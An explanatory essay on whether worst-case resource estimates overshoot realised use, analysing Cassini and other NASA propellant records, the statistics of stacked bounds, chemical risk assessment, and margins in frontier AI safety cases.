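# Do worst-case safety margins overshoot actual resource use? Evidence from spaceflight, engineering and AI

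## What a worst-case estimate claims, and when unused margin shows bias

A worst-case estimate is the amount of a resource, such as propellant, power, money or time, that a plan might need if things go badly. Engineers routinely provide for that amount, so some of it stays unused when things go normally. On Artemis I, the uncrewed flight beyond the Moon in 2022, the service module generated 20% more power than engineers first expected and consumed about 25% less than they predicted, according to NASA's *Analysis Confirms Successful Artemis I Moon Mission, Reviews Continue*.

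One flight is not enough to establish whether worst-case estimates are systematically too high, and on this flight liftoff did more damage to the mobile launcher than NASA had expected, including about 60 broken panels and cabinets. The question now also matters to AI developers, who argue that a model is safe to release because its measured abilities are well below a danger level. Unused margin alone doesn't show that an estimate was biased, so we also need to know what the estimate was meant to cover.

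### Expected use, margins and bounds

*Expected use* is the average amount a plan would consume if someone could run it many times. *Margin* is the amount planned above expected use to cover uncertainty. A *bound* is a stated upper limit on use. For example, a 95% bound is a level that use should exceed in only 5% of cases. *Realised use* is what the project actually consumed, and an *exceedance* is a case in which realised use was above the bound. A bound's *nominal rate* is the share of exceedances it allows for, which is 5% for a 95% bound. A bound is *calibrated* if exceedances occur at the nominal rate over many cases. A 95% bound that none of a thousand projects exceeds is too high, because about 50 of them should exceed a calibrated one.

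NASA's *PP&C Glossary*, written for the agency's project planners, defines margin in nearly the same way, as an allowance for uncertainties and risks in budget, schedule and technical performance. It adds that projects typically set margins early and use them as the work proceeds. A project can therefore end with no margin left without having gone wrong.

Planned and realised figures also have to measure the same thing, which is hard to ensure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide harm from cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. This roughly thirtyfold gap doesn't show whether the estimator was cautious, because complaints to one country's police give only a lower bound on the true figure, and the estimate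 also counts spending on defence.

### What a perfect estimate leaves over

Suppose the need for some resource follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the need follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that cannot fall below zero and are occasionally far above their typical value. If the median need is 100 units and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.3, about two thirds of cases fall between 74 and 135 units.

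The top 5% of a bell curve begins 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the 95% bound is 100 × e^(1.645 × 0.3), or about 164. The mean of a lognormal is slightly above its median, at 100 × e^(0.3²/2), or about 105. A planner who knows the distribution exactly and provides 164 units will leave an average of 59 unused, or 36%. Half of all cases will leave at least 39% unused. One case in twenty will run short, by about 23 units on average.

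Nothing in this example is biased. The leftover comes entirely from the spread of possible needs, and it grows with that spread:

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Mean use | 95% bound | Average share unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 118 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 105 | 164 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 113 | 228 | 50% |

So one of two perfectly calibrated planners can leave more than three times as large a share unused as the other, simply because the first works on a less predictable problem.

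A bound can be too low even when much of the provision goes unused. If the planner assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 and provides 164 units, but the true value is 0.5, an average of 31% of the provision goes unused. An auditor who looked only at average leftovers would conclude that the provision could be cut, but use exceeds the bound in 16% of cases, more than three times the nominal rate.

### Three complaints about caution

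People who call an estimate too conservative may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

They may mean that the average estimate is too high. To check this, compare expected use with the mean of realised use over many cases, and leave the bound out of it. (Compare like with like, too: in the lognormal example a planner who quotes the median, 100, as "expected" will look nearly 5% too low without having made any mistake about the distribution.)

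People who say a worst-case bound overshoots may mean that use exceeds it less often than the nominal rate. Counting exceedances can test this, but it takes a long record, because ten projects in a row will stay under a calibrated 95% bound about 60% of the time.

Calling a margin excessive may also mean that the burden of carrying it outweighs the protection it gives. Counting how often use exceeded the estimate can't establish that unless we also know the burden of carrying an extra unit and the harm from running out. A calibrated 95% bound is too cautious if a shortage only means a second delivery, but reckless if it means losing a crew.

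An estimate can be too high on average and still set its upper bound too low. For example, a planner might estimate a median need of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the logarithm, and so provide 118 units. If the true median is 90 and the true standard deviation is 0.3, mean use is 94 units, compared with the 101 the planner expected. But use exceeds 118 units in about 18% of cases, because the planner was much too sure of the estimate. Lowering the estimate to correct the average would also lower the bound and make the shortages worse.

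### Where margin comes from

Much of the disagreement about whether margins are too large comes from lumping together allowances that exist for different reasons. The four main kinds of allowance leave different evidence in the record.

The lognormal example describes random error. Engines fire slightly too long or too short, deliveries come early or late, and nobody can know beforehand which. Planners often handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a distribution. Random errors partly cancel when they add up, though not in every case. NASA warns its schedulers of "merge bias", where a milestone that depends on several parallel tasks is late if any one of them is late, so it slips more often than any single task does.

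Engineers can also allow for bad conditions by computing what a system would need in the coldest weather or the weakest sunlight and providing that much. On nearly every day of its life, the system will meet milder conditions and use less. The unused margin then reflects those milder conditions. It may also reflect a poor estimate, but checking that would require recalculating the need under the actual conditions and comparing it with what the system used.

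A project's resource needs grow during development. An early spacecraft design lacks brackets, cables and fixes for problems that nobody has found yet, and the spacecraft's mass rarely falls as engineers add them. Planners therefore allow for a lot of growth at the start and less as the design settles. Whether these margins look too large depends on when they are checked, since the same project can have a generous margin at its first review and none at launch.

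Unlike the other margins, reserves against a damaging shortage are not really estimates. NASA defines management reserve as budget that managers withhold for control and cost risk, with no specific task assigned to it. Its proper size depends on how much damage a shortage would do. Money left over at the end does not show that a forecast was wrong, so the reserve can be criticized only for its cost.

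Real plans mix these allowances, sometimes by accident. Schedulers at NASA may place buffers (blocks of spare working days) in front of critical tasks. According to the glossary, they should delete the buffers before running a Monte Carlo simulation, because otherwise the simulation treats the spare days as work, adds random delays on top, and perhaps overstates the risk of the whole schedule. An outsider who saw only the final date couldn't tell how much of the caution came from the forecast and how much from padding left in by mistake.

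### What "worst" means

"Worst case" is a worse label than it looks, since it covers at least three kinds of statement.

Sometimes it means a percentile, as in a 95% bound. NASA uses percentiles for budgets and schedules: a project's confidence level is the probability that it finishes on or before a target date, and its joint confidence level is the probability that it meets its cost target and its schedule target together. A result of 70% comes with a nominal rate of 30%. If thirty projects in a hundred miss such a target, the planners have got it exactly right, however bad the headlines. (With a joint level of 70%, each target taken separately is at least that likely to hold, so counting cost overruns alone would be the wrong check.)

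A worst-case estimate is sometimes a physical limit. A battery cannot deliver more energy than it stores, and a probe receives the least sunlight its orbit permits when it is at the far end of that orbit. One genuine exceedance refutes such a limit, but a long record without one does not show that the limit is too cautious, because nobody predicted how often use would reach it.

Very often, a worst-case estimate is a judgement by an experienced person, who picks a combination of misfortunes that seems bad but believable. This can be a sensible way to design something, but the person usually does not say whether they had in mind one case in twenty or one in ten thousand. Anyone can later count how often reality was worse, but there is no stated rate to compare the count with. Of the three meanings, only the percentile gives a rate that can be checked against a record, but many disputed margins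 rest on judgement.

### Distance from a danger level

In AI, the argument from margin usually appears in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It quotes the British defence ministry's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. The reader is supposed to assume the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise.

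For current models, the simplest argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. To make this argument from inability, a developer needs a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which it has committed to apply stronger safeguards. The developer also needs elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine but commitments on elicitation in only seven.

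The gap between a model's measured ability and the threshold is a margin in the sense that it covers the possibility that the model can do more than was measured. Measured ability corresponds to expected use, and what people manage to get out of the model after release corresponds to realised use. An exceedance would be the discovery that people can get more out of the model than the threshold allows. The gap shrinks when someone finds better prompts, attaches better tools or trains the model further. Use alone does not shrink it, whereas a burn depletes propellant. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an explicit buffer for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and for further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

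The analogy with propellant fails in some respects. An engineer can choose a bigger tank, but a developer should not move a threshold to suit the model. A model's distance from a threshold is also hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI defines its "High" level for cyberattacks by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own level by the expected additional harm, so the same model can be past one and short of the other. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. Outsiders often cannot check the distance either, because companies rely on internal tests.

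Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to argue in safety cases that a system is safe because they cannot find problems with it at release, whereas aerospace engineers also rely on the decisions they made throughout the design. The objection seems right about margins. A wide gap below the threshold may mean that the model is weak or that the test is weak, and the test score alone is not enough to tell which. Poor elicitation makes the gap look wider than it is, while a threshold set well below the level of real danger makes it narrower than it needs to be, and the same safety case can contain both errors.

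Some AI safety claims can be tested against a record. The pattern in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a claim that the measured rate of some failure, with safeguards in place, is at or below a set threshold within a statistical confidence interval. Testers can check that by running enough trials. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues instead sets an objective of a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. No deployment will last long enough to produce an exceedance rate for that. But the argument that a model meets this objective relies on the developer's forecast of what the model could do, and observers can compare that forecast with what people later got the model to do.

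## Propellant for course corrections: predicted and flown

Spacecraft navigators predict the size of each engine burn and determine it afterwards from radio tracking, so their records can be used to test worst-case estimates. They measure both the predicted and actual burn in *delta-v*, the change of speed that the engines must supply, in metres per second (m/s). Delta-v can stand in for propellant because the two are related by the rocket equation, Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the speed of the exhaust and m₀ and m₁ are the spacecraft's mass before and after the burn.

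A spacecraft needs part of its mission's delta-v to fly the planned route, even if nothing goes wrong. The rest is for correcting errors, whose size nobody knows beforehand.

### How navigators budget for errors

Williams, Bhat and You, in *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Commissioning Phase Maneuvers*, describe the method for SMAP (Soil Moisture Active Passive), a NASA Earth satellite. The rocket was to release SMAP slightly too low on purpose. The satellite's own thrusters would then raise it to its working orbit and correct whatever the rocket had got wrong. The simulation went like this:

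1. The computer draws a launch error. It picks errors in the orbit's highest point, lowest point, tilt and orientation from bell curves. The rocket maker's guide supplied the three-sigma values (three standard deviations): 10 km for each height, 0.1 degrees for the tilt and 30 degrees for the orientation.
2. It moves the satellite forward to the date of the next burn, allowing for air drag and the Earth's uneven gravity.
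3. It chooses a burn. A set of rules stands in for the human navigator and respects the satellite's limits, such as a maximum of 10 m/s for any burn that changes the orbit's height.
4. It performs the burn imperfectly, with errors in thrust and pointing, and returns to step 2 until the satellite reaches its working orbit.
5. It adds up the burns, then starts again with a new launch error, 5,000 times in all.

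The totals from the 5,000 simulated missions averaged 18.6 m/s. The budget used the 99% value, 25.4 m/s, which only 50 of the missions exceeded.

More can go wrong on missions to other planets. Vaquero, Hahn and colleagues (2017), in *A Linear Analysis for the Flight Path Control*, simulated the last months of Cassini, NASA's Saturn orbiter. They sampled the error left by the last moon flyby, the error in locating the spacecraft by radio, the inaccuracy of the burns, the small pushes from thrusters that turn the craft, and the drag of Saturn's upper atmosphere. Navigators compute each correction from the spacecraft's estimated position, so an error in locating it makes the burn slightly wrong, and a later burn has to fix that.

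The SMAP planners could have taken the simpler approach of assuming that every launch error would be at its three-sigma value, in the unhelpful direction, and budgeting 31.5 m/s for the full correction. But a single error that large happens in only about one launch in 370, and all of them together would be far rarer. The tank could hold only 80 kg of propellant, and early in development the planners expected the full correction and the climb to use most of it. Using the 99% value cut the allocation by about a fifth. It also gave the budget a stated probability of being enough, which the three-sigma case lacked.

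Budgeting each burn separately at 99% would have overshot by even more, because one launch seldom needs an unusually large correction of both the tilt and the height. The means for the seven burns (or groups of burns) add up to exactly 18.6 m/s, while their separate 99% values add up to 34.5 m/s.

Even so, 25.4 m/s is probably higher than a true 99% value. In step 4, Williams and colleagues gave every burn a three-sigma execution error, always in a direction that did not help. They then added 5% to each burn because real burns take time and the simulated ones are instantaneous. The mean of 18.6 m/s includes the same padding, so if SMAP used less than that after launch, it wouldn't by itself show that the planners had overestimated the launch errors.

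### Cassini's 488 predictions

Cassini left Earth in 1997, entered orbit around Saturn in 2004 and burned up in the planet's atmosphere in 2017. It toured the system using the gravity of the moons, mostly Titan, to bend its path. For a typical flyby, navigators scheduled three burns: one to aim at the moon, a small one about three days before the encounter to refine that aim, and a "clean-up" burn about three days afterward.

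The *Cassini Final Mission Report 2018* (2018) lists nearly all of Cassini's course corrections. Navigators designed 492 manoeuvres and flew 360. For almost every one, a table gives the predicted mean, the standard deviation, a 95% bound and the delta-v reconstructed from tracking, so readers can check the forecasts by hand.

There is a 95% bound for 488 manoeuvres. Counting cancelled burns as zero, realised use exceeded the bound in 44 cases (9%), compared with about 24 expected from a calibrated bound. Counting only flown burns raises the rate to 12%, but leaves out the cancelled burns, where the need turned out smallest. On this count the bounds were too low, by more than chance would easily explain if the burns were independent.

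The totals prompt the opposite criticism. The table below starts at the end of 2005 because the earlier years include a few very large planned burns, such as the 627 m/s burn that put Cassini into orbit, which would dominate the totals. "Predicted" is the sum of the means. The sum of the 95% bounds would be much larger, and nobody expected to need that much propellant.

| Period | Burns with a bound | Above the bound | Predicted, m/s | Flown, m/s | Flown below predicted |
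|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2005 – Jun 2007 | 68 | 3 | 102.8 | 91.9 | 11% |
| Jul 2007 – Apr 2009 | 68 | 6 | 189.1 | 184.5 | 2% |
| Apr 2009 – Sep 2010 | 73 | 9 | 132.4 | 129.5 | 2% |
| Sep 2010 – Nov 2012 | 71 | 11 | 56.9 | 49.9 | 12% |
| Nov 2012 – Mar 2015 | 72 | 6 | 46.1 | 39.1 | 15% |
| Mar 2015 – Jul 2017 | 66 | 5 | 33.4 | 31.0 | 7% |
| Whole period | 418 | 40 | 560.6 | 525.8 | 6% |

Cassini used less than the predicted mean in all six periods. From November 2012 to March 2015 (manoeuvres 335 to 406), it used 39.1 m/s, while the predicted means added up to 46.1 m/s. Even so, six of the 72 burns (8%) exceeded their bounds. The 15% gap between the totals was the widest of the six periods, so it is not typical. In the two years before that, the mean predictions were too high overall, but the bounds on individual burns were too low. The total was 12% below the prediction, while 11 of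 71 burns exceeded their bounds, three times the intended rate.

The percentages also understate the average forecast error, because most of each total is for the reference route, which involves little guesswork. From November 2012 to March 2015, that route alone needed 36.1 m/s. The predicted means included about 10.1 m/s more for errors, but the flown burns used only about 3.0 m/s beyond what the route needed, so the forecast allowance for uncertainty was too high by a factor of three.

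### What happened around single burns

Manoeuvre 171, in November 2008, is the largest exceedance in the table. Navigators predicted a mean of 1.35 m/s and a 95% bound of 2.81 m/s, but the burn used 5.15 m/s. The engine delivered the amount they requested to within 0.01 m/s, so the error was in predicting how much they would request. The report does not give the reason. The burn four days earlier also exceeded its bound, so the two overruns may share a cause. The next three manoeuvres offset some of the excess, using a total of 0.8 m/s against a forecast of 1.9 m/s.

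By contrast, the navigators cancelled manoeuvre 122, a clean-up after a Titan flyby in July 2007 with a predicted mean of 1.04 m/s and a bound of 2.10 m/s. The next burn took 0.43 m/s against a forecast of 0.38 m/s, so skipping the clean-up saved nearly all the propellant it would have used.

Cancelling a manoeuvre doesn't always save propellant. In March 2010 the navigators cancelled manoeuvre 239, which had a predicted mean of 1.24 m/s. Manoeuvre 240 then took 3.00 m/s, far above its predicted mean of 1.73 m/s and its bound of 2.33 m/s. The two manoeuvres together had a forecast of 2.97 m/s, very close to the 3.00 m/s used. The table still records an exceedance because the velocity change forecast for 239 was made in 240 instead.

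Much of the excess may come from bounds that assumed the previous burn would take place. Of the 129 burns that came straight after a cancelled one, 23 (18%) exceeded their bounds. Of the other 359, 21 (6%) did, close to the 5% expected from the bounds. This does not explain all of the excess. In eight of the 23 cases, the navigators had expected the cancelled burn to be smaller than the later excess, though skipping a small burn can make a larger one necessary later, because an uncorrected error usually grows with time.

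Velocity change can also shift from one burn to another when navigators fly both. For September 2007, the mean forecast was 10.1 m/s for manoeuvre 128 and 3.0 m/s for manoeuvre 129. The navigators made nearly all of the change in the first, which took 13.5 m/s, and the second needed only 0.1 m/s. Manoeuvre 128 exceeded its bound by 2.0 m/s, the second-largest exceedance in the table, but the two burns together used only 0.4 m/s more than forecast.

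Most of the other exceedances are tiny. In 28 of the 44 cases, the burn exceeded the bound by less than 0.05 m/s, and these overruns total about 0.5 m/s over twenty years. All 44 total 8.7 m/s, half of it from manoeuvres 128 and 171. The number of exceedances is therefore a poor guide to whether Cassini was ever in danger of running short of propellant.

These problems affect the totals much less, because propellant use that shifts between neighbouring burns still counts in the same total unless the burns fall in different periods. The finding that Cassini used less propellant than predicted is therefore more reliable than the finding that it exceeded its bounds too often.

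### Why the totals came in low

More than four fifths of the shortfall came from clean-up manoeuvres, which are scheduled after a flyby. Between November 2012 and March 2015, the predicted means for the 24 clean-ups added up to 9.3 m/s, a fifth of the total forecast, and Cassini used 3.5 m/s. The other 48 manoeuvres used 35.6 m/s against a forecast of 36.8 m/s.

The size of a clean-up manoeuvre depends mainly on how far the spacecraft missed its aim point at the moon. The flybys were most likely more accurate than assumed in the simulations. If so, the assumed errors were too large, which biased this part of the forecast towards caution.

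The navigators' own accounts place more emphasis on what they did in flight. NASA's *One Final Burn* (2017) explains that the team skipped manoeuvres because the spacecraft was often too close to its intended path for a correction to be worth starting the engines. Julie Webster, who managed spacecraft operations, said the team did not like to do burns below 10 millimetres per second.

*Flyby Error Analysis Based on Contour Plots for Cassini Tour* (Gist, Goodson and colleagues, 2009) describes charts the team could use to decide whether to skip a burn. The charts show how much delta-v the rest of the tour would need, depending on where Cassini passed the moon. If the spacecraft was not exactly on target but was heading for a point where that delta-v was low, the team could accept the error and cancel the approach burn or the clean-up burn.

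The team grew more careful with propellant as it became scarcer. Hernandez, Wagner and colleagues (2016) write in *Cassini Maneuver Experience Through the Last Icy Satellite Targeted Flybys* that designing manoeuvres to preserve propellant was "of paramount importance" at that stage. This fits the table, where the gap between forecast and use was wider after September 2010 (12%) than in the five years before (4%).

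Actual propellant use therefore depended partly on the forecast, because people who expect to run short start to save and then use less than they expected. A padded estimate of the errors and skilful management after them both leave propellant in the tank, so the table cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require comparing the actual flyby misses with the misses that the navigators fed into the simulation.

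### Where the unused propellant went

According to ASK Magazine (2013), Cassini flew only 112 of the 161 manoeuvres planned for its first four years at Saturn and kept "substantial consumables margins". It still had plenty of propellant in 2008. NASA then extended the mission twice, and that propellant supplied the spacecraft for nine more years.

The second extension, called the Solstice Mission, began in September 2010. According to Smith (2009), a large part of the difficulty in planning it was cutting fuel consumption enough for the tanks to last until 2017. Cassini used more than 8 m/s a month between July 2007 and April 2009, but about 1.4 m/s a month between November 2012 and March 2015 (see table). Planners achieved most of this reduction by choosing a route with fewer large burns.

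*Flight Path Control Design for the Cassini Solstice Mission* describes a tour designed to use all the available propellant, with a statistical margin averaging 0.6 m/s per encounter, or 42 m/s over 70 flybys. Sturm, Barber and Roth (2015) report that by October 2014 the tanks held 2.5% of the original propellant for the main engine and 37% of that for the small thrusters. A single combined figure would have hidden how little propellant remained for the main engine.

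Vaquero and colleagues estimated that Cassini had about 27 m/s left for manoeuvres in February 2017. Its last 22 orbits passed between Saturn and its rings, and without any corrections its position might have drifted by nearly 8,000 km. Keeping it close to the planned path from the first of those orbits would have taken 25 to 30 m/s, roughly all that was left. The navigators therefore let Cassini drift during the early orbits and planned three burns to control most of the rest, with a combined 99% value under 1.5 m/s.

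The three burns took 0.32 m/s altogether. Their predicted means added up to 0.68 m/s, so Cassini used less than half of the expected amount and about a fifth of the 99% figure. But the final burn, on 15 July 2017, took 0.143 m/s, which exceeded its 95% bound of 0.084 m/s.

*How Cassini Managed to Live Such a Long and Useful Life* reports that Cassini entered Saturn's atmosphere with about 1% of its fuel left. In it, Todd Barber, the lead propulsion engineer, says the figure was uncertain enough to keep the team constantly nervous about the last manoeuvres. The spacecraft had no fuel gauge, so he worked out the remaining load indirectly. The margin therefore had to cover uncertainty about both how much fuel remained and how much the mission would need.

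MESSENGER, which orbited Mercury from 2011 to 2015, used almost all of its propellant. *Spacecraft Trajectory Planning and Execution for the MESSENGER Mission* (McAdams, Bryan and colleagues, 2017) lists about 597 kg of liquid propellant at launch and less than 4 kg before impact, much of it trapped where the engines could not reach it. After the spacecraft entered orbit, only about 13% of the main fuel load and 3% of the oxidiser were left for a planned one-year stay. The team extended the stay by 3.1 years by using the reserves slowly and accepting more risk near the end. When the fuel was gone, they vented the tanks' pressurising helium through the thrusters and gained another 4.7 m/s of velocity change.

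An empty tank at the end of a mission is therefore weak evidence about the original forecast. MESSENGER had enough spare propellant for three extra years, and had used all of it by the end. For missions that can be extended, the fair comparison is between the forecast for the original mission and the propellant used up to its planned end, because any later use reflects a decision about what to do with the surplus.

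### One burn on the way to the Moon

Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's Artemis programme, is a single recent case. On 2 April 2026, the main engine of its Orion spacecraft fired for five minutes and 50 seconds to send four astronauts towards the Moon, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026). Propellant use was within 5% of predictions, according to SpaceNews' *Artemis 2 in good shape cruising towards the moon*, which reported on a 3 April briefing by Orion programme manager Howard Hu. The article does not state whether use was above or below the predictions.

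The radio station WFMD reported the same figure as within 5% of the predicted usage *limits*, which would mean that most of the margin had gone. Given how pleased Hu was with the engine, the 5% more likely refers to expected use, which would mean that the forecast was good. The percentage is also hard to convert to a weight, because NASA's figure of about 1,000 pounds of fuel burned looks far too low. An engine of this kind producing 6,700 pounds of thrust for 350 seconds should use something like 7,000 pounds of fuel and oxidiser.

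Because the burn was accurate, Orion did not need an eight-second correction scheduled for 3 April, and controllers skipped it (*Smooth Sailing for Artemis Crew So Far*, 2026). Flight director Judd Frieling said they would combine it with the next correction, a day later. As with Cassini's cancelled burns, the propellant saved therefore depends on how large the next correction was.

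## How stacked worst-case assumptions add up

Cassini's navigators stated a 95% bound for each burn, but a mission planner also needs a figure for many burns together. Adding up the separate bounds would be an example of *stacking*, which means adding or multiplying several separately cautious estimates into one total. The total is usually far more cautious than any of the individual estimates.

### Adding bounds

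Take two burns, each with a delta-v that follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Each has a 95% bound of 11.645 m/s, so the bounds add up to 23.29 m/s. But an unusually large first burn will often come with an ordinary second one. The standard deviation of the total, σ, is given by

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two burns and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if the burns vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

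If the burns are independent, the standard deviation of their total is √2, or about 1.41 m/s. The 95% bound on the total is then 20 + 1.645 × √2, or about 22.33 m/s. The stacked figure of 23.29 m/s is a 99% bound.

Adding the two bounds amounts to using σ₁ + σ₂ as the standard deviation of the total, which overstates the variance σ² by 2(1 − ρ)σ₁σ₂. The excess shrinks as the correlation ρ rises. It is zero at ρ = 1, where a bad first burn guarantees an equally bad second one, so adding the bounds is exactly right.

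The overshoot grows with the number of items. For n independent errors of equal size, the stacked margin grows in proportion to n, while the margin needed for a 95% bound grows only in proportion to √n. The margins below are in units of one item's standard deviation.

| Number of items | Stacked margin | Margin needed | Chance of exceeding the stacked total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 in 20 |
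| 2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million |

Independence has the same effect when things are either on or off. Suppose a pipe supplies 100 taps and each runs 3% of the time. If people use them independently, more than eight taps run at once only 0.3% of the time, so a pipe that can supply all 100 has about twelve times the capacity it needs. But in a stadium at half-time, everyone uses the taps together, and a pipe sized for eight would be far too small.

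Adding bounds can also give a total that is too low when the risk comes from rare, large events. Suppose two independent parts each have a 4% chance of failing, and each adds 100 to the total if it fails and nothing otherwise. The 95% bound for each part is zero, because it adds nothing in 96% of cases, so the bounds add up to zero. But the chance that at least one part fails is 7.8%, so the 95% bound for the total is 100.

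### Seventy-two Cassini burns

The *Cassini Final Mission Report 2018* lists a predicted mean and a 95% bound for each of the 72 manoeuvres from November 2012 to March 2015. The means add up to 46.1 m/s and the bounds to 65.0 m/s, so a planner who budgeted for every manoeuvre at its 95% bound would hold a margin of 18.9 m/s over the total of the means.

If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the 72 squared standard deviations, or 1.84 m/s. Multiplying this by 1.645 gives a margin of 3.0 m/s, so the 95% bound for the whole period is about 49.2 m/s and the stacked margin is six times too large. Under these assumptions, the stacked total is more than ten standard deviations above the mean, which is far too extreme to test against any record.

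Six of the 72 burns exceeded their bounds, yet the bounds added up to 26 m/s more than the 39.1 m/s that Cassini used. The total can therefore be much too high even when the individual bounds are set slightly too low.

The true 95% figure is probably a little higher than 49.2 m/s. The size of a single burn doesn't follow a bell curve, because it can't be less than zero and is occasionally several times its mean. The sum of all 72 burns is closer to a bell curve but still doesn't match it, because four of the burns contribute half of the variance.

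Independence matters more. The following table shows the 95% bound for the total if every pair of burns had the same correlation.

| Correlation between burns | Standard deviation of the total, m/s | 95% bound of the total, m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 49.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 52.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.4 | 55.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 10.2 | 63.0 |

(Even at a correlation of 1 the result stays 2 m/s below the stacked total. The navigators' bounds allow for the long upper tails of single burns, and on average they lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the means.)

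A correlation of only 0.1 between forecast errors doubles the margin needed, because 72 burns make 2,556 pairs and each pair adds a little to the uncertainty in the total. The record suggests that the errors were not independent. Actual use was 7.1 m/s below the predicted mean, which is 3.8 standard deviations if the errors were independent. On that assumption, if the forecasts were correct, a shortfall that large would occur about once in 15,000 such periods.

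If the navigators used the same overestimate of flyby errors for every clean-up burn, the forecasts for those burns would all be too high. A planner who does not know whether a shared input is right has to treat the resulting errors as correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the shortfall is less than two standard deviations and no longer very surprising. Skipping a burn has the opposite effect, but only on a few pairs of neighbouring burns, while a shared assumption can affect hundreds of pairs.

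### Multiplying bounds

Analysts usually estimate the harm from pollution by multiplying inputs such as the concentration of a chemical, its potency (the cancer risk per unit of dose) and the number of people exposed. According to *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994), if each input is an upper percentile, the result lies at a higher percentile than any of the inputs. Bogen calls this "compounded conservatism" or "creeping safety".

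Factors that multiply follow the same mathematics as burns, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose three independent factors are lognormal and their logarithms each have standard deviation s. An analyst who sets each factor at its 95th percentile adds 3 × 1.645s to the logarithm of the median product. The logarithm of the true product has a standard deviation of √3 × s, so the analyst's estimate is 3 × 1.645 / √3, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median on the log scale. That is the 99.8th percentile. Because s cancels out, the percentile doesn't depend on how uncertain the factors are.

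This result depends on the spreads being equal. If one factor has a spread of 1 and the other two have spreads of 0.1, the stacked estimate is only at about the 97.5th percentile, because one factor supplies nearly all of the uncertainty. Correlation also lowers the percentile, as it does with sums. When the spreads are equal and each pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5, the stacked estimate is at about the 98th percentile.

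If five equal lognormal factors each have a 5% chance of being too low, their product has about a one in 8,500 chance of being too low. Some critics of cautious risk assessment instead multiply the five chances together to get 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, which makes the effect of stacking look much larger than it is. Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), points out that this counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low. The product can also be too low when one input is far below the truth, even if the other four are too high.

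Finkel's comparison is a little unfair to the critics, because he compares the 99.8th percentile for three factors with their figure for five. With three factors, their method gives one chance in 8,000, and the correct answer is about one in 460. Their method is still off by a factor of 17, but nobody disputes that the stacked estimate is well above the 95th percentile.

*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) uses two measures of the overshoot: the percentile that the stacked estimate actually reaches, and the ratio of the stacked estimate to the true value at the intended percentile. The two can give very different impressions. In the table below, the median total is set at 1, and the stacked estimate is at the 99.8th percentile in every row.

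| Spread of each factor (s) | Mean of the total | True 95th percentile | Three 95th percentiles multiplied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 17 | 139 | 8 |
| 2.3 | 2,840 | 706 | 86,000 | 122 |

Stacking worst-case assumptions roughly doubles the answer when the inputs are well known, which many engineers would accept, but multiplies it by a hundred when they are poorly known. Besides these simple products, Cullen examined five published simulations and found that caution compounded dramatically in some and less notably in others.

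Finkel's best argument is in the last row of the table. He considers three factors that might each be 100 times higher or lower than the best estimate. Their product has such a long upper tail that its mean is four times its 95th percentile, so a regulator who replaced the stacked assumptions with the true 95th percentile would be using a figure well below the average risk. Multiplying the three 90th percentiles gives about 7,000, only two and a half times the mean. An estimate that is very unlikely to be too low is therefore not necessarily excessive, if the rare cases in which it is too low are bad enough.

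### The argument over chemical risks

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided that after a clean-up under Superfund, the American programme for contaminated land, no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above the goal. Burmaster and Harris argue in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that the agency told assessors in its guidance to combine so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups would protect people far more than it had intended. If an assessor multiplied three independent 95th percentiles of equal spread, about 0.2% of people would face a risk above the goal.

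This complaint is stronger than the general one that regulators are timid, because the critics could check the agency's method against the nominal rate it had stated.

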